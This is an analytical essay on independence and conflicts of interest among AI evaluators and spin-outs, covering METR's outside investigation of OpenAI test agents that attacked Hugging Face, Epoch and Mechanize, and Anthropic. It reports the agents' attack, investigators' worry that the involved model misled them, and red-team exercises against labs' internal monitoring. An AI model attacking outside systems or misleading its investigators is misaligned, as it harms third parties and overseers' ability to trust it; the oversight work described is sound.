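Companies also need to trust METR with their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the company, but few colleagues can check the work. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, though it believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either.

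### The investigation of August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

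Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no payment. On 29 July they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation, its plans to fix the problem, related behaviour during training, and events after 13 July.

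A day before that agreement, METR had published its view of what a thorough outside investigation would need. The table compares those requirements, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, with what the investigators got.

| What METR said a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Use of one model, but not the research model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either |
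| Complete transcripts or the original test environments | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

METR had also said that narrower investigations could establish basic facts sooner, so accepting these terms was consistent with its own standard. Access improved during the work. OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises, but it invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. For the third, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts that it had found with a simple search.

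To check whether this larger set was complete, the investigators then took 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Any outside investigator can use this method when a company chooses the evidence. If the work had ended after two days, the public report would have been based on a small sample selected by the company under investigation.

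OpenAI also gave the investigators free credits for its models. They used about $400,000 worth in six days, nearly 5 percent of what METR spent in all of 2024. They needed AI to read so much material, but the model they used was one of those involved in the incident, and they said they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Another company's model might have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to let it read the transcripts.

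The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. One such note concerns how OpenAI trained the research model. The investigators also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft. Readers can't tell which changes those were, and a published list would have helped.

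Involving two organizations added less of a second opinion than one might think. In METR's copy of the report, Wijk and colleagues describe Greenblatt as a METR contractor, and METR now lists him among its technical staff.

Even so, the report contained findings embarrassing to OpenAI, and the investigators could speak about them afterwards. In a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), one of them called the attack a major warning and perhaps the last one. METR also kept its access. In October it reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new weaknesses.

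The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* thought OpenAI's terms were far too restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates American plane crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies refuse. Forlini (2026) also noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed some things.

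The reader has a point about scope. The August terms set a good precedent for access to transcripts and staff, but a bad one for who chooses the questions. Another company could cite them to keep outsiders from examining its safeguards, which may be what the public most needs to know about.

### Matching safeguards to ties

No single safeguard deals with every tie. A conflict-of-interest policy is more useful if it names the tie that each rule is for.

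| Tie | Safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A spouse, close friend or recent job at the company | Recusal, meaning the person takes no part in assessments of it | Colleagues may still want to spare the person trouble |
| Shares in the company | Divestment, or recusal until a sale is possible | Family and friends may still own shares |
| A promise not to criticize the company | A written release before the person starts work | Confidentiality terms still apply |
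| Dependence on the company for access | A published agreement covering scope, redactions and exit | The company can refuse next time |
| Dependence on one funder | Mixed funding, with no donor able to close the organization | Several donors may share the same views or investments |

Recusal works best for junior staff. If Barnes, METR's chief executive, took no part in anything involving OpenAI, she would miss much of METR's work. For a former job, a time limit of perhaps two years makes more sense, while a marriage or a large shareholding calls for recusal as long as it lasts. When the director has the conflict, a board member without one should approve the report.

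Funders also need rules on conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy prohibited its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list and from trading on confidential information. Rules like these stop staff from using what they learn from grantees for profit. But they don't require anyone to sell shares they already own, so a grantmaker who owns shares in a lab should also stay out of decisions about grants to organizations that evaluate it.

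A published agreement is the easiest safeguard in the table to adopt, and evaluators are most likely to get one before the company has seen any results. It should at least commit both sides to announcing when an assessment has started and whether it finished.

### What the parent loses

In a study of Silicon Valley law firms, Phillips found that a firm was more likely to fail after its lawyers left to start another. The parent loses some of what helps a spin-out survive, such as experienced people and their contacts.

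This finding applies only partly to charities. Clients often follow a lawyer to a new firm and immediately take their fees with them, whereas a donor can fund both the parent and the spin-out. Lawyers may also leave because a firm is already in trouble, so their departure isn't always the cause. ARC lost its evaluations team, its treasurer and a grant equal to about 60 percent of its assets, yet in 2026 Resolution described ARC as scaling up. Timaeus merged into Resolution, so it didn't recover as a separate organization.

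The parent is most at risk when departing staff also ran something that others relied on. Before agreeing to a separation, its board can list what each of them does outside the departing project. When ARC's treasurer left, for example, someone else had to manage its money. The board should also calculate how many months the parent could operate after any parting grant.

Abramo, D'Angelo and colleagues (2012) provide some evidence on whether academics who start companies neglect their research. In *An individual-level assessment of the relationship between spin-off activities and research performance*, they studied 382 Italian academics who founded companies between 2001 and 2008. They ranked each founder against everyone in the same field at Italian universities, from 0 (lowest) to 100 (highest). The founders averaged 67 for number of publications and about 60 for impact.

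For 131 of the founders, Abramo and colleagues could compare the three years before the company began with the three years after. The founders' average rank for publications rose by only 0.09 points, while their average rank for impact fell by 2.25 points. Chance could easily explain the fall in impact, because individuals varied so much that the true average change could be anywhere from a fall of about 6.5 points to a rise of 2. Some individuals' ranks changed much more than the average, and one founder's rank for publications fell by more than 70 points.

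Other studies had different results. According to Abramo and colleagues, Buenstorf found that directors at Germany's elite Max Planck institutes published less and were cited less after founding companies. Abramo and colleagues object that he didn't adjust for differences between fields. The institutes may also differ from ordinary universities.

The Italian founders remained on the faculty, with life tenure and pay that depended on seniority. The result therefore applies best to someone like Yoshua Bengio, who kept his professorship when he launched LawZero. It applies less to researchers who leave their university, as Daniel Murfet did when he gave up tenure to join Timaeus. A study by Toole and Czarnitzki, which Abramo and colleagues also cite, is closer to that case. It found a significant loss to nonprofit research when academics took jobs at companies.

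A university can therefore lose less by offering a founder a part-time post than by making them choose between the university and the spin-out. A small charity can seldom do this, because it needs a full-time director whose main interest is the charity.

### Rivalry for staff and funders

New organizations also take people from groups other than their parents. METR competes for staff with other nonprofits as well as with AI companies. Resolution wrote in its launch post that a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found organizations partly limits how fast funders can spend money well, and it expects to recruit some of those researchers. It also doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, so it could take mentors from groups that train beginners while training none itself.

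Resolution proposed several remedies. It asked for ideas on how the field could create posts like postdoctoral fellowships for younger researchers with their own agendas. It intends to publish quickly and openly unless a review finds that the work could be misused. It also hopes to share its tools for automating research with partner organizations, though security rules may prevent this.

These remedies would spread ideas and tools, but they would not replace the senior researchers that smaller groups lost. Mentoring would come closer to doing so. If Resolution reaches 40 staff and one in five of them supervises a junior researcher, that would create eight training places. Resolution could also let new hires spend a day a week with their old group for the first year. It would lose some of their time, but it has more money to make up for that than the groups they left.

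A second rivalry is over money. Resolution is preparing to raise more than $1 billion if its approach works, at least ten times its initial goal of $100–150 million. Few donors could contribute much to that, and some of them already support smaller groups. Resolution says it will speak up for those groups with funders and may pass money on to them. Both would help, but a small group might hesitate to criticize an organization that recommends it to donors. It would be safer for a funder to set aside money for smaller groups itself.

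A parent and its spin-out can avoid some of this by asking a shared funder, before they separate, whether a grant to one will reduce the funding the other can expect. If so, the parent should know before it agrees to a parting grant.

### Epoch and Mechanize

Training people in AI safety doesn't commit them to it. Someone who recruited for AI safety workshops between 2018 and 2020 later recalled that the participant they had most clearly influenced quit an unrelated job a few months later to help OpenAI build more capable models.

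In April 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI to found Mechanize. The company makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data that AI developers can use to teach models to do people's jobs. Its stated goal is to make it possible to automate the whole economy. Mechanize counts as a spin-out under the test used here because all three founders came from Epoch.

Critics said that Epoch, an organization supported by AI safety donors, had trained people who would now speed up AI. They worried that Mechanize might rely on Epoch's work, and Oliver Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch for using Epoch's tests. Epoch publicly wished Mechanize's founders well, which some critics took as approval.

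In February 2023 Epoch asked for money to cover its work until September 2025. One critic argued that if Epoch's outlook changed during that period, it might have spent donations in ways the donors would not have chosen. The critic suggested that a nonprofit in that position might owe its donors a refund, but didn't claim that Epoch did.

The founders saw their work as beneficial and expected broad automation to make people much richer. Barnett called the company a bet that most of AI's value will come from such automation. The founders had long said openly that they doubted AI would turn against humanity. Their defenders said that Epoch had promised research on where AI was heading, and that its donors had received it.

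Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said he was staying. He had started Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He now favored faster development on balance, because people alive today could benefit sooner. He added that these views were his own, that his staff's opinions varied, and that people who disagreed with him used Epoch's work. For example, *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid and dangerous progress from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, drew on it.

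The accusation of betrayal against Mechanize's founders seems weak, because they had not hidden their views and nobody identified a promise they had broken. The separate objection to the company's work depends on how strong the case is that faster automation is dangerous. It also depends on whether the company succeeds, and most start-ups fail.

Epoch could have prepared better by stating its mission earlier. Sevilla's mission statement came two months after the departure, and donors would have found it more useful before they gave. Epoch could also have required staff who were planning a company to tell the director and stop working on any unpublished tests the company might use. A licence could have set terms for commercial use of those tests. Hiring only people who worried about AI risk would probably have been a mistake, since forecasts benefit from disagreement among forecasters.

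A funder had fewer options. It could have asked about the leadership's views at each renewal, or paid only for named public reports. But anyone can use a public report, including companies that want to build AI faster, so a funder who can't accept that shouldn't pay for this kind of research. Coefficient Giving seems to have accepted it, since its largest grant to Epoch came in October 2026, 18 months after the departure, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*.

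### Anthropic

Anthropic is a much larger case. Its founders left OpenAI partly out of concern for safety and then built a competitor. Its supporters argue that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have a leading company that takes the dangers seriously. Such a company can study the most capable models directly and show that a safety practice is affordable, which makes it harder for rivals to refuse to adopt it.

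There are signs that other companies follow Anthropic's example on safety. METR developed an early version of the idea that companies should add safeguards as their models reach certain levels of ability. Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a policy, in September 2023, and by December 2025 METR had compared twelve published policies. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. It published a similar exercise at OpenAI seven months later. However, the Hugging Face incident happened between the two and may explain OpenAI's decision to allow the exercise better than Anthropic's example does.

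Critics argue that another well-funded competitor gives every company less time to be careful. Anthropic employs many safety researchers who might otherwise work at organizations that don't sell models, and it pays them partly in shares. Some critics have asked how employees can assess its models impartially if advising against a release would lower the value of their own shares.

The disagreement depends largely on what would have happened without Anthropic. OpenAI and Google were already building large models in 2021, and if they would have moved almost as fast without a third rival, the added competition did little harm. It also matters whether the companies that copied Anthropic's policies became safer or only improved their written policies.

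Anthropic's benefits are easier to document than its harms. Anyone can count published policies, but nobody outside a company can see a safety test that it shortened because Anthropic was about to release a model. Critics claim that Anthropic intensified competition, and they are probably right, since a strong new competitor usually speeds up an industry. Whether the safety gains outweighed the harm is much less certain.

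OpenAI could not legally have stopped its staff from founding a rival in California. It might have kept some of them by settling the dispute over strategy or by giving them real authority over when to release a model. However, Dario Amodei's later account suggests he would have preferred to leave anyway.

The first investors had more influence. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't determine when its directors should stop building or releasing a model. The investors could have made their $124 million conditional on outside evaluation of every major model and on a written rule, enforceable by someone outside the company, for when it would delay a release. The founders would have had the most reason to accept such terms in 2021, before they had customers or other investors to satisfy.
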